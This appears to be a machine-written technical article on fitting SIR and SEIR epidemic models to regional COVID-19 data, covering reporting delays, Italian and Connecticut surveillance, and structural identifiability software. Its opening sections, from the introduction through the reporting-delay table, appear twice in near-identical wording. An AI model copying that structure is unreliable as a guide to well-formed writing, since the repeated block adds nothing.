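# Fitting compartmental epidemic models to regional surveillance data: identifiability, parameter estimation and forecast reliability

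## Compartmental models and the regional data they are fitted to

A compartmental epidemic model divides a population into groups by disease state, such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and uses equations to describe how many people move from one group to the next each day. Epidemiologists use these models to estimate how fast an infection is spreading and how the epidemic may develop. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams fitted them to the daily figures that regional health authorities published for new cases, hospital patients and deaths. Fitting a model means adjusting its unknown numbers, called parameters, until its curves are close to the published data.

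A model can match all the reported counts and still be badly wrong about undetected infections or about how many patients will need a hospital bed next month. Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem with undetected infections in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, using a nine-compartment model of Italy. They fitted the model to four official series (people isolating at home, hospital patients, detected recoveries and deaths) 500 times from different starting guesses, and kept the 40 fits with a relative error below 1.4%. All 40 followed the four series closely but differed widely in their estimates for the groups that no series measured, including people with undetected, asymptomatic infections.

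The second failure occurred in a model that Morozova, Li and Crawford ran for Connecticut state officials and described in *One year of modeling and forecasting COVID-19 transmission to support policymakers* (2021). Its early projections overestimated the number of patients in hospital during the summer of 2020. The share of infections that became severe had dropped sharply after the first wave and hospital stays had become shorter, but the projections still used the older values.

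### From SIR to SEIR

The simplest model in common use, SIR, is named after its three groups: susceptible, infectious and recovered. In the equations here, Z denotes the recovered group because R usually denotes the reproduction number.

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dZ/dt = γI

S, I and Z are numbers of people, N is the whole population, and dS/dt is the change in S per day. The transmission rate β is the number of people whom one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. It equals the number of contacts a person has per day times the chance that a contact passes the infection on. The factor S/N scales β down as susceptible people become scarcer. People leave the infectious group at rate γ, so the mean infectious period is 1/γ days. One infectious person in a fully susceptible population therefore infects R = β/γ others on average, and once immunity has built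 up, the average is βS/(γN). Some papers write the infection term as βSI, without N. This changes the units of β, so anyone borrowing a value from the literature should check which form it came from.

Many infections, COVID-19 among them, have a latent period in which an infected person cannot yet infect others. The SEIR model gives these people a group of their own, E for exposed, which they leave at rate σ:

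dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dZ/dt = γI

The mean latent period is 1/σ days. Most COVID-19 models extend either the SIR or the SEIR model. Massonis, Banga and Villaverde (2020), in *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, collected 36 model structures from 29 articles, nearly all of them recent, and sorted them broadly into these two families. The extensions added compartments for groups such as asymptomatic, quarantined, isolated or hospitalised people.

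The equations rest on two assumptions. The first is a constant rate of leaving each group, which implies that the time people spend in it follows an exponential distribution. With a mean latent period of 4 days, 22% of people would become infectious within a day of catching the virus, which is biologically unrealistic. Modellers who need realistic timing split E or I into several consecutive stages. The second assumption is that everyone in the region mixes at random. This clearly did not hold in Connecticut, where residents of nursing homes and other closed settings accounted for about 73% of COVID-19 deaths by the end of October 2020. Morozova and colleagues had to estimate how many hospital patients came from such places and exclude them before fitting. Their first version had treated all hospitalisations and deaths as coming from one well-mixed population, which can inflate the estimates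 of both transmission and past infections.

### Hospital and death compartments

Planners care about beds and deaths, so most regional models carry the flow further. A minimal extension sends a fraction h of infections to hospital, H, when they leave the infectious group. Patients leave hospital at rate κ, after a mean stay of 1/κ days, and a fraction m of them die and enter D:

dH/dt = hγI − κH

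dD/dt = mκH

dZ/dt = (1 − h)γI + (1 − m)κH

The equations for S, E and I are unchanged. This version leaves out deaths outside hospital and infections that patients pass on. The much more detailed Connecticut model separates asymptomatic, mild and severe infections, lets 1.5% of contacts cross into neighbouring counties, and has an overflow compartment for severe cases who cannot be admitted because hospitals are full and who face a higher risk of death.

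Fitting requires distinguishing flows from stocks. Daily admissions are a flow, hγI, and occupancy, the number of patients in hospital on a given day, is a stock, H. In a steady state, H equals daily admissions times the mean stay, so if stays shorten from ten days to eight, occupancy falls by a fifth even though daily admissions have not changed. Someone who fits H with a fixed κ will mistake that fall for a drop in transmission.

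### An example region

The running example is an invented region of 1,000,000 people. Its epidemic follows an SEIR model with a mean latent period of 4 days (σ = 0.25 per day) and a mean infectious period of 5 days (γ = 0.20 per day). Early on, infections grow at r = 0.10 per day, doubling every 6.9 days. The ascertainment fraction ρ, the share of infections that are ever reported as cases, is 0.25.

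The growth rate fixes β once σ and γ are known. While S is still close to N, both E and I grow in proportion to e^(rt), and putting that into their equations gives

(r + σ)(r + γ) = βσ

so β = 0.35 × 0.30 / 0.25 = 0.42 per day and R = 0.42 / 0.20 = 2.1. On the day when the region has 1,000 infectious people it also has 1,200 in the latent period, and 420 more are catching the infection. Of those 420, 105 will eventually become reported cases. If they fall ill at the rates that Morozova and colleagues estimated for Connecticut residents outside closed settings, 3.4% needing hospital and 0.43% dying, they will produce about 14 admissions and fewer than two deaths.

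The value of ρ is realistic as an average. *Estimated COVID-19 Burden* (US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 2022) puts the reported share of infections at 1 in 4.0 between February 2020 and September 2021, with an uncertainty interval from 1 in 3.4 to 1 in 4.7. Hospitalisations and deaths were reported more completely, at 1 in 1.9 and 1 in 1.32. Counts are incomplete because most people without symptoms never take a test, some sick people never seek care, tests miss some infections, and some death certificates omit the disease.

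### What each series counts, and how late

An observation model links the infections in the equations to the counts in the newspaper. For cases, leaving out noise, it is

C(t) = ρ Σ w(k) X(t − k)

where C(t) is the number of cases reported on day t, X is the number of new infections per day (βSI/N), and w(k) is the share of reports that appear k days after infection. Admissions and deaths have similar links with fractions and delays of their own.

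Estimates of the delays differ. Challen, Brooks-Pollock and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 serial intervals*, combined incubation times with British hospital records and obtained the means in the table. The spread of the delays matters as much as the mean. For deaths, the central 95% of delays ran from 3.6 to 42.9 days.

| Series | What it counts | Quantity in the model | Mean days from infection to event (Challen and colleagues) | Share reported in the US (CDC) |
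|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | People with a positive test | ρX, delayed | 6.4 (to the test) | 1 in 4.0 infections |
| Admissions | People entering hospital that day | hγI | 7.6 | 1 in 1.9 |
| Occupancy | Patients in hospital that day | H | Depends on length of stay | No estimate |
| Deaths | People who died with the disease | mκH | 16.0 | 1 in 1.32 |

American estimates of these delays are longer. CDC's *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios* (2021) gives about 6 days from exposure to symptoms and a median of 4 to 6 days from symptoms to hospital admission for adults, which makes 10 to 12 days from infection to admission. Among adults who died, the median time from first symptoms to death was 16 to 19 days. The longer delay to admission is probably safer to use, because many of the British records had symptoms starting on the day of admission, and Challen and colleagues suspected that staff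 had entered that date when they did not know the real one.

Test results take time to reach the surveillance data. *Relaxing restrictions at the pace of vaccination increases freedom*, a modelling study of Germany, assumes that half of laboratory results arrive on the day after the test, 30% on the second day and the rest later. With another day for reporting, the average delay is 2.8 days.

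## Compartmental models and the regional data they are fitted to

A compartmental epidemic model divides a population into groups by disease state, such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and uses equations to describe how many people move from one group to the next each day. Epidemiologists use these models to estimate how fast an infection is spreading and to forecast its course. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams fitted them to the counts of new cases, hospital patients and deaths that regional health authorities published daily. Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters, the unknown numbers in its equations, until its output is close to the published figures.

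A model can match all the reported counts and still be badly wrong about undetected infections, or about how many patients will need a hospital bed next month. Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, demonstrated the first of these errors with a nine-compartment model of Italy. They fitted the model 500 times, from different starting guesses, to four official series (people isolating at home, hospital patients, detected recoveries and deaths) and kept the 40 fits with a relative error of no more than 1.4%. All 40 followed the four series closely but differed widely in their estimates for the groups that no series measured, including people with undetected, asymptomatic infections.

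The second failure occurred in Connecticut, where Morozova, Li and Crawford ran a model for state officials, described in *One year of modeling and forecasting COVID-19 transmission to support policymakers* (2021). Its early projections overestimated the number of patients in hospital during the summer of 2020. After the first wave, the share of infections that became severe had dropped sharply and hospital stays had grown shorter, but the projections still used the earlier values.

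### From SIR to SEIR

The simplest model in common use, SIR, is named after its three groups: susceptible, infectious and recovered. In the equations here, Z denotes the recovered group because R is also the usual symbol for the reproduction number.

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dZ/dt = γI

S, I and Z are numbers of people, N is the whole population, and dS/dt is the change in S per day. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. It equals the number of contacts per day multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the infection. The factor S/N scales β down as susceptible people become scarcer. People leave the infectious group at rate γ, so the mean infectious period is 1/γ days. One infectious person in a fully susceptible population therefore infects R = β/γ others on average. Once immunity has built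 up, the average is βS/(γN). Some papers write the infection term as βSI, without N, which changes the units of β, so a published value can't be used safely without knowing which form it came from.

Many infections, COVID-19 among them, have a latent period in which an infected person cannot yet infect others. The SEIR model gives these people a group of their own, E for exposed, which they leave at rate σ:

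dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dZ/dt = γI

The mean latent period is 1/σ days. Most COVID-19 models extend either the SIR or the SEIR model. *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Massonis, Banga and Villaverde, 2020) collected 36 model structures from 29 articles and sorted them broadly into these two families. Most had extra compartments, such as ones for asymptomatic, quarantined or hospitalised people.

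The equations rest on two assumptions. The first is that people leave each group at a constant rate, which implies that the time they spend in it follows an exponential distribution. With a mean latent period of 4 days, 22% of people would become infectious within a day of catching the virus, which is unrealistic. Modellers who need better timing split E or I into several consecutive stages. The second assumption is that everyone in the region mixes at random. This clearly failed in Connecticut, where about 73% of COVID-19 deaths by the end of October 2020 had been among residents of nursing homes and other closed settings. Morozova and colleagues had to estimate how many hospital patients came from such places and exclude them before fitting. Their first version had treated all hospitalisations and deaths as coming from one well-mixed population, which can inflate estimates of both transmission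 and past infections.

### Hospital and death compartments

Planners care about beds and deaths, so many regional models carry the flow further. A minimal extension sends a fraction h of infected people to hospital, H, when they leave the infectious group. Patients leave hospital at rate κ, after a mean stay of 1/κ days, and a fraction m of them die and enter D:

dH/dt = hγI − κH

dD/dt = mκH

dZ/dt = (1 − h)γI + (1 − m)κH

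The equations for S, E and I are unchanged. This version leaves out deaths outside hospital and any infections that patients pass on. The Connecticut model is much more detailed. It separates asymptomatic, mild and severe infections, allows 1.5% of contacts to be with neighbouring counties, and has an overflow compartment for severe cases who cannot be admitted because hospitals are full and who face a higher risk of death.

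Fitting requires distinguishing flows from stocks. Daily admissions are a flow, hγI. Occupancy, the number of patients in hospital on a given day, is the stock H. In a steady state, H equals daily admissions times the mean stay, so if stays shorten from ten days to eight, occupancy falls by a fifth even though just as many people are falling seriously ill. Someone who fits H with a fixed κ will mistake that fall for a drop in transmission.

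### An example region

The running example is an invented region of 1,000,000 people with an SEIR epidemic. The mean latent period is 4 days (σ = 0.25 per day) and the mean infectious period is 5 days (γ = 0.20 per day). Early on, infections grow at r = 0.10 per day, doubling every 6.9 days. The ascertainment fraction ρ, the share of infections that are ever reported as cases, is 0.25.

The growth rate fixes β once σ and γ are known. While S is still close to N, both E and I grow in proportion to e^(rt), and putting that into their equations gives

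(r + σ)(r + γ) = βσ

so β = 0.35 × 0.30 / 0.25 = 0.42 per day and R = 0.42 / 0.20 = 2.1. On the day when the region has 1,000 infectious people it also has 1,200 in the latent period, and 420 more are catching the infection. Of those 420, 105 will eventually become reported cases. If they fall ill at the rates that Morozova and colleagues estimated for Connecticut residents outside closed settings, 3.4% needing hospital and 0.43% dying, they will produce about 14 admissions and fewer than two deaths.

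The value of ρ is realistic as an average. *Estimated COVID-19 Burden* (2022), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimates that 1 in 4.0 infections were reported between February 2020 and September 2021 (uncertainty interval 1 in 3.4 to 1 in 4.7). Counts of hospitalizations and deaths were more complete. Surveillance undercounts because people without symptoms mostly go undetected, some sick people never seek care, tests miss some infections, and some death certificates omit the disease.

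### What each series counts, and how late

An observation model links the infections in the equations to the published counts. For cases, leaving out noise, it is

C(t) = ρ Σ w(k) X(t − k)

where C(t) is the number of cases reported on day t, X is the number of new infections per day (βSI/N), and w(k) is the share of reports that appear k days after infection. The sum runs over all delays k. Admissions and deaths have similar links, with fractions and delays of their own.

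*Meta-analysis of the severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 serial intervals* (Challen, Brooks-Pollock and colleagues, 2021) combined incubation times with British hospital records to obtain the mean delays in the table. Individual delays varied widely, with the central 95% for deaths running from 3.6 to 42.9 days.

| Series | What it counts | Quantity in the model | Mean days from infection (Challen and colleagues) | Share reported in the US (CDC) |
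|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | People with a positive test | ρX, delayed | 6.4 (to the test) | 1 in 4.0 infections |
| Admissions | People entering hospital that day | hγI | 7.6 | 1 in 1.9 |
| Occupancy | Patients in hospital that day | H | Depends on length of stay | No estimate |
| Deaths | People who died of the disease | mκH | 16.0 | 1 in 1.32 |

American estimates of the delay from infection to hospital admission are longer than the British ones. CDC's *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios* (2021) gives about 6 days from exposure to symptoms and a median of 4 to 6 more days to admission for adult patients, or 10 to 12 days in total. The longer delay is probably safer to use, because many of the British records listed symptoms as starting on the day of admission, and Challen and colleagues suspected that this date was sometimes entered when the true onset date was unknown.

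Testing and reporting add to the delay between infection and a published case. A modelling study of Germany, *Relaxing restrictions at the pace of vaccination increases freedom*, assumed that half of laboratory results arrive the day after the test, 30% on the second day and the rest later, and that reporting takes another day, for an average of 2.8 days. Adding the 6.4 days from infection to test gives a total delay of about nine days. In the example region, where 420 people are catching the infection today, the case count published today would be about 43, because there were 171 new infections nine days ago and a quarter of them reach the count. Deaths can lag far more. In the CDC's case records, the median adult death took a further 23 to 28 days to be reported. This is why Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, treated cases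 as the leading indicator, despite their faults.

Regions also differ in which date they assign to a case. *COVID-19 dynamics in Madrid (Spain)* reports that Madrid's surveillance system used the laboratory date or, if that was missing, the date of symptom onset, admission or notification. Dates of testing or reporting blur the curve of infections because they depend on laboratories and people's habits as well as on the disease. *Bayesian back-calculation and nowcasting for line list data during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes this problem in detail.

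### Lombardy in the Italian data

Italy's Civil Protection Department (Dipartimento della Protezione Civile) published one of the best-known regional datasets of the pandemic. According to the department's *Emergenza Coronavirus*, the regions entered their figures by 4:30 each afternoon, the health ministry checked them within the hour, and the department put them online at 6:30. *COVID-19 in Italy* (Morettini, Sbrollini and colleagues, 2020) lists the fields for each region: patients on ordinary wards, patients in intensive care, people isolating at home, recoveries, deaths, total cases and tests. All are recorded by date of notification. The hospital fields give occupancy, and the original list did not include daily admissions.

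One field in the Italian data, whose name means "new currently positive", was easy to mistake for the number of new cases. It recorded the daily change in the number of people currently positive, which is new cases minus recoveries and deaths. The two quantities can differ widely. In Lombardy, a region of about ten million people, the cumulative total rose by 1,776 cases between 19 and 28 September 2020, while the number currently positive rose by only 399.

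Daily case counts can vary with the day of the week. Ministero della Salute's *Aggiornamento casi Covid-19* (2020), the Italian health ministry's daily sheet, lists 243 new cases from 21,721 tests in Lombardy on Saturday 19 September, and 119 from 7,933 tests on Monday 28 September. Cases halved over those nine days, but the share of tests that were positive rose from 1.1% to 1.5%, and hospital occupancy, including intensive care, rose from 307 to 337. The drop in cases was probably due to reduced testing over the weekend. By 11 November, when the ministry recorded 8,180 new cases in a day and 7,671 people in hospital, the increase was too large for weekday effects to hide.

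A seven-day average removes most of the weekly rhythm but does not correct for slower changes in who can get a test. Indiana probably had 274,000 infections by 1 May 2020 but only 18,630 confirmed cases, according to estimates reported in CIDRAP's *US COVID cases likely more than double official count, experts say*, which gives a ρ of about 0.07. For Connecticut, Morozova and colleagues estimated an average ρ of 0.36 up to March 2021, with swings that the volume of testing alone did not explain. Such changes in ρ can be mistaken for epidemic growth. If ρ doubles over two weeks while infections stay level, reported cases grow at 0.05 per day, half the growth rate of the example region.

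Revisions can be larger than any of this. In January 2021 Lombardy amended the records of symptomatic patients from which Italy's national health institute (ISS) calculated the reproduction number, R, and the institute's *Note on the data from Lombardy* (2021) confirmed that the estimate had changed as a result. According to the news site Blitz Quotidiano, the number of people with first symptoms in the relevant fortnight went from 14,180 to 4,918 and R from 1.4 to 0.88, so the estimate now indicated a shrinking epidemic instead of a growing one. Ordinary reporting lags have the opposite effect, making counts for the latest days too low until late reports arrive. The remedy in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* is to count cases by date of first symptoms and drop the most recent dates before fitting.

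In small regions, chance also has a larger effect on daily counts. With an average of 1.8 deaths a day, the example region would record none on about one day in six, even if every death were registered immediately. Lopez and colleagues found that case forecasts generally had more skill relative to a simple baseline in larger jurisdictions than in smaller ones.

The data available for fitting these models are now sparser. Italian regions have reported weekly instead of daily since August 2023, according to ISS's *Bollettino sorveglianza integrata COVID 19* (2025), and they still revise their figures. In the United States, CDC no longer receives national case reports, and its *Preliminary Estimates of COVID-19 Burden* use data from hospitals serving about 10% of the population.

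### Three uses of a fitted model

People fit these models for three purposes, and success at one is no guarantee of success at another.

The estimate of a parameter such as β or R depends on the structure of the model as well as on the data. With the same 5-day infectious period, the example region's growth of 0.10 per day implies R = 1.5 in an SIR model and R = 2.1 in the SEIR model. Morozova and colleagues estimated R at 4.7 for Connecticut at the start of the epidemic, well above CDC's best estimate of 2.5. They warned that their figure depended on assumptions about initial conditions and that the early growth curve alone could not identify it. Before trusting an estimate, a modeller has to ask whether perfect data would determine the parameter uniquely (structural identifiability) and whether the noisy data at hand determine it precisely enough (practical identifiability).

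Reconstructing hidden states means estimating quantities that no data series measures, above all the number of people already infected. Case counts alone cannot determine ρ, so the reconstruction needs an assumption or outside evidence. In Connecticut, antibody surveys provided such evidence, and they agreed with the model's estimate that 5.2% of the population had been infected by the beginning of June 2020.

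Forecasting means predicting the counts themselves, and over a short horizon it can succeed while the other two fail. Suppose a modeller of the example region believes that ρ is 0.5 when it is really 0.25. While infections are few, both values give the same case curve, with next week's cases double this week's. But if nothing slowed the epidemic, about 82% of the region would eventually be infected, which means 205,000 reported cases with the true ρ and 410,000 with the mistaken one. The forecast of admissions would double as well, because the modeller would infer half as many early infections and so have to double the share of infected people who need a bed to match the early hospital figures.

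## Which parameters perfect data could determine

Structural identifiability analysis tests whether each parameter in a model could be determined from continuous, noise-free data, assuming the model is correct. For the example region, it shows whether any case series, however long or clean, could separate ρ = 0.25 from ρ = 0.5.

A parameter is globally identifiable if no other value of it could produce the same series, whatever values the other unknowns take. It is locally identifiable if only a finite number of other values could, and non-identifiable if a continuous range of values could. Observability is the same property for a hidden state, such as the number of infectious people on a given day. In *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, Alsammani (2026) requires these definitions to hold only for almost every combination of parameter values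 and starting states, so a classification can be wrong in special cases.

When a model's parameters are only locally identifiable, two different sets of values can fit the data equally well. In Alsammani's SEIR model with hospital admissions as the only data, swapping the rate of leaving the latent stage with the rate of leaving the infectious stage doesn't change the admissions curve. A latent period of 4 days and an infectious period of 5 days therefore fit exactly as well as a latent period of 5 days and an infectious period of 4 days.

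*Identifiability and Observability in Epidemiological Models* (Hamelin, Iggidr and colleagues, 2020) traces the term "structural identifiability" to Bellman and Åström in 1970. Epidemic modellers were slow to adopt it. When Hamelin and colleagues searched the American Mathematical Society's database of reviews, they found 68 publications for epidemics and parameters but only 4 for epidemics and identifiability.

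### Eliminating the hidden states

The input-output method takes a model's equations and removes every quantity that nobody measures. Liyanage, Saucedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl*, illustrate it with two hidden quantities, x₁ and x₂, and one measured series, y:

dx₁/dt = ax₂

dx₂/dt = −bx₁

y = x₁ + c

Differentiating y once gives ax₂, and differentiating it again gives −abx₁. Since x₁ = y − c, this means

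d²y/dt² = −ab·y + abc

The equation now contains only y, its second derivative and the parameters. Anyone with the perfect curve can read off y and its second derivative at two times, solve two linear equations for ab and abc, and divide to get c. But a and b appear only as a product, so neither is identifiable. For example, a = 2 and b = 3 give the same curve as a = 1 and b = 6 if x₂ starts at a different value.

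The same procedure works on the SIR model. Suppose the reported series is a constant share of the infectious population, y = ρI, and write g for its growth rate, (dy/dt)/y. The equation for I gives

g = βS/N − γ

S is still in there. Differentiating once more and substituting for dS/dt and I removes it:

dg/dt = −(β/ρN)(g + γ)y

With perfect data, a plot of (dg/dt)/y against g would be a straight line with slope −β/(ρN) that crosses zero at g = −γ. The crossing point gives γ, and the slope gives the ratio β/ρ because N is known from the census, but the series does not determine β or ρ separately. *Identifiability and Observability Analysis for Epidemiological Models* (2025) carries out the same elimination with the population scaled to 1. Hamelin and colleagues likewise found that, with N known, this model is identifiable if the series counts every infectious person or every recovery, but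 not if it counts an unknown share of infectious people.

Simplifying a model does not always make its parameters easier to determine. If recovered people lose their immunity at rate μ, they return to S at a rate of μ(N − S − I) per day, which adds enough terms to the input-output equation to determine β, γ, μ and ρ. This return rate relates the hidden states to the known population size N, a relation that the model without waning immunity lacks. *Identifiability and Observability Analysis* warns against assuming that the simpler model must have the same properties because it has one parameter fewer.

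### The same cases from half as many infections

The SEIR model has the same gap, and a direct substitution is the easiest way to see it. Let the reported series be ρσE, the share ρ of people who become infectious each day. Now multiply S, E and I by any number c, divide β and ρ by c, and leave N, σ and γ alone. New infections become

(β/c)(cS)(cI)/N = c·βSI/N

so every flow in the model is c times as large, as it has to be if every group is. The reported series becomes (ρ/c)σ(cE) = ρσE. It has not changed on any day, and it never will.

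In the example region, c = 0.5 describes an epidemic in which half the population was immune before it began.

| | Everyone susceptible at the start | Half the region immune at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible at the start | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| β (per day) | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| ρ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| In the latent period on the example day | 1,200 | 600 |
| Infectious on that day | 1,000 | 500 |
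| Cases reported that day | 75 | 75 |
| Infections by the end | 820,000 | 410,000 |
| Reported cases by the end | 205,000 | 205,000 |

The reproduction number in a fully susceptible population is 2.1 in one column and 4.2 in the other, but the effective reproduction number, βS/(γN), which governs the epidemic's actual growth, is 2.1 in both.

Some of the range is physically impossible. With the true values in the left-hand column, c cannot exceed 1, because the region would then need more susceptible people than it has inhabitants. It cannot fall below 0.25, because ρ would then exceed 1. Even with a perfect case series, ρ could therefore lie anywhere between 0.25 and 1, and β anywhere between 0.42 and 1.68. Alsammani points out that such inequalities bound a continuous ambiguity but cannot remove it.

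Knowing the number of susceptible people at the start removes this ambiguity. If the virus is new and S(0) = N, then c must be 1, and β and ρ are both identifiable. Liyanage and colleagues used software to obtain the corresponding result for an SEIR model in which every case is reported but N is unknown. The rates of leaving the latent and infectious stages (σ and γ here; they write k for σ) were globally identifiable, but β and N were not, because they enter the equations only as β/N. When all the starting numbers were treated as known, every parameter was identifiable.

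Only the depletion of susceptible people provides information about ρ. Early growth does not depend on ρ, but growth later slows, and it slows sooner if each reported case represents more infections. With ρ = 0.25, 2,500 reported cases mean 10,000 infections in the region, by which point the growth rate has dropped from 0.100 to about 0.098 per day. If ρ were 0.5, the same 2,500 cases would mean only 5,000 infections and a growth rate of about 0.099. At 25,000 reported cases, the two rates would be roughly 0.083 and 0.092. Perfect data would distinguish the two values of ρ at either point, but a difference of 0.001 per day is far too small to detect in real counts.

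The result also depends on the assumption about S(0). If 10% of the region was already immune and the modeller did not know it, setting S(0) = N would make the estimates of β and ρ both 10% too low, and the fit would still be perfect. S(0) = N was a reasonable assumption for COVID-19 in early 2020. It is clearly false for a model fitted from the start of a later wave, and unless the modeller has some other measure of immunity, S(0), β and ρ can again be rescaled together without changing the fit.

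### Adding hospital and death data

Admissions and deaths don't determine the total number of infections in the hospital model from the previous section. Admissions in that model are hγI, where h is the fraction of infected people who go to hospital. If I is multiplied by c and h is divided by c, admissions stay the same, and so do occupancy and deaths, which follow from them. With c = 0.5, h doubles from 3.4% to 6.8% and all four series are unchanged. Each series counts an unknown share of infections, so adding more series of this kind would not determine the total.

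Comparing admissions with occupancy gives κ, and so the mean length of stay. Comparing deaths with occupancy gives the fraction of patients who die. The extra series also make the ratio h/ρ identifiable, roughly the number of admissions per reported case.

Alsammani's version of the hospital model gives similar results. With admissions alone, every parameter is non-identifiable except σ, which is locally identifiable. Adding a series of new infections determines the scale of the epidemic, but the values of σ and the rate of leaving the infectious stage can still be swapped without changing the model's output, unless σ is fixed from clinical data on the incubation period. The discharge rate remains non-identifiable without occupancy data. This analysis assumes that the added series counts every infection. If it counts only an unknown fraction, as case reports do, the rescaling is possible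 again and the data no longer determine the scale.

The tutorial by Liyanage and colleagues covers eleven models, several with more than one choice of data. The table gives the results that matter most for regional COVID-19 models.

| Model and data (Liyanage and colleagues) | Identifiable if the starting numbers are unknown | Identifiable if they are known |
|---|---|---|
| SEIR, new cases | σ, γ | All |
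| SEIR with deaths, new cases only | σ | All |
| SEIR with deaths, new cases and deaths | All | All |
| Model with a presymptomatic stage, new cases only | σ | σ and the two rates of leaving the presymptomatic stage |
| The same model, new cases and deaths | Transmission from symptomatic people, their recovery and death rates; σ locally | All |
| Model with undetected infections and hospital, new cases and admissions | σ, γ, the hospitalisation rate | All except the rates of recovery and death in hospital |
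| The same model, with deaths as well | Those three and both hospital rates | All |

In the last row, the reporting fraction and the transmission rates for detected and undetected infections are non-identifiable even with three data series together when the starting numbers are unknown. This agrees with the rescaling argument.

The third row seems to contradict it, since two series there determine everything without knowledge of the starting numbers. They can do so partly because the model has no ascertainment fraction, and partly because N in the infection term βSI/N is the living population, which shrinks with each death. Perfect data would show how that shrinkage affects transmission, and the population size could be worked out from it. The model depends on this effect to pass the test, but in the example region, with fewer than two deaths a day among a million people, the effect is less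 than two parts in a million per day, which is too small for any health department to detect.

### What the software does, and where it disagrees

For models much larger than SIR, the algebra is too long to do by hand. Alsammani sorts most of the available programs into two families. Programs in the first, including DAISY, the web application COMBOS and the free Julia package StructuralIdentifiability.jl, eliminate the hidden states, as above. Programs in the second, such as STRIKE-GOLDD, expand the measured series in powers of time and check whether changes in the parameters would alter the coefficients independently. SIAN combines this kind of expansion with algebraic methods.

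The test can be very quick on a small model. Alsammani timed StructuralIdentifiability.jl on six models with at most five states, and each global analysis took less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop. For other models, the time is hard to predict from the number of states. In benchmarks that Alsammani cites, a cell-signalling model with twelve states took about 40 seconds, a model with only four states took about 400 seconds, and one with fifteen had not finished after five hours.

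Liyanage and colleagues ran their models through several programs. StructuralIdentifiability.jl and DAISY gave closely matching results, but DAISY returned nothing for the presymptomatic model with cases only or for two versions of an Ebola model. StructuralIdentifiability.jl could handle those three only after the researchers simplified the equations by hand. SIAN's results mostly matched too, though for some models it could establish only local identifiability. COMBOS produced no results for any model, including the simple ones.

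STRIKE-GOLDD gave some different answers. In one model, an SEIR variant, a fraction ρ of infected people develop symptoms, and the data are the new symptomatic cases, ρσE. With known starting numbers, StructuralIdentifiability.jl and DAISY classed every parameter as identifiable, but STRIKE-GOLDD classed ρ as non-identifiable. The first day's value is ρσE(0). Since E(0) is known and all the programs classed σ as identifiable, dividing the first day's value by σE(0) gives ρ, so STRIKE-GOLDD's answer must be wrong for this case as stated.

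A second disagreement concerns another variant, in which symptomatic and asymptomatic people both transmit, each group at its own rate. StructuralIdentifiability.jl classified both rates as identifiable when the starting numbers are known, while STRIKE-GOLDD classified neither as identifiable. The positive result depends on how infected people are initially divided between the two groups. New infections enter the groups in fixed proportions, and any initial departure from those proportions decays at rate γ. The two transmission rates have separate effects on the data only while that departure lasts. With a 5-day infectious period, 95% of the departure has gone after 15 days. If the groups start in exactly those proportions, the rates cannot be separated at all.

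When a user of StructuralIdentifiability.jl declares the starting numbers known, the package treats them as arbitrary known values. Alsammani warns that specific values, such as zero recovered people at the start of an epidemic, can make an identifiable parameter unidentifiable or the reverse, so they need a separate check.

Programs that eliminate hidden states can also overstate identifiability. Alsammani gives a small example in which x never changes and the two measured quantities are x and θx + θ². An observer gets only two constants, which give a quadratic equation for θ with two solutions, so θ is not globally identifiable. However, θ appears as a coefficient in the input-output equations, which suggests global identifiability, and DAISY reports it as globally identifiable. StructuralIdentifiability.jl makes an additional check and prints a warning that its result holds only for repeated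 experiments with different starting values. Modellers cannot rerun a regional epidemic, so they should not rely on a result that comes with this warning.

### The models published during the pandemic

Massonis and colleagues checked published COVID-19 models for these problems. They took the 36 model structures they had collected and varied which data series were available and which parameters could change over time, making 255 versions. They reported results separately for each parameter and hidden state, and gave no overall count of models that failed. Such a count would mean little, because the same model can fail with one data series and pass with another.

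The results for individual models show how much identifiability depends on the data. In one of the SIR models, if the data are an unknown fraction K of the infectious population, neither K nor β is identifiable, but β becomes identifiable if the data are the whole infectious population. The same is true of one of the SEIR models. The disease and the equations are the same in both versions. The identifiable version assumes that surveillance finds every infectious person, which was never true for COVID-19.

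Parameters are harder to identify if they can change over time. In the example region, S(0) = N made ρ identifiable because the depletion of susceptible people slowed the growth of cases. If β may take any value on any day, a fall in β can explain the same slowing. A modeller who believes that ρ is 0.5 can then match the case series exactly, with β falling from 0.42 to 0.40 by 100,000 infections. A 5% drift in transmission, which a change in people's behaviour could easily cause, can therefore hide a twofold error in the number of infections.

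### Restoring identifiability

Liyanage and colleagues name three ways to repair a model that fails: add data, fix some parameters from outside knowledge, or reformulate the model.

Additional data help only if they remove the model's particular ambiguity. Resolving the rescaling problem requires data that measure people instead of an unknown share of them. Alsammani describes proofs by Pant and colleagues that, in an SIR model with an unknown population size and data on new infections, knowing the number of recovered people on a single day makes every parameter globally identifiable. An antibody survey is the nearest real equivalent. In the example region, a survey taken after 100,000 infections would find antibodies in about 10% of people if everyone had been susceptible at the start. Under the rescaled version it would find them in about 55%, assuming that the earlier immunity came from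 infection and that the test could still detect it. Sampling an existing series more often does not improve structural identifiability, because the test for it already assumes a continuous record.

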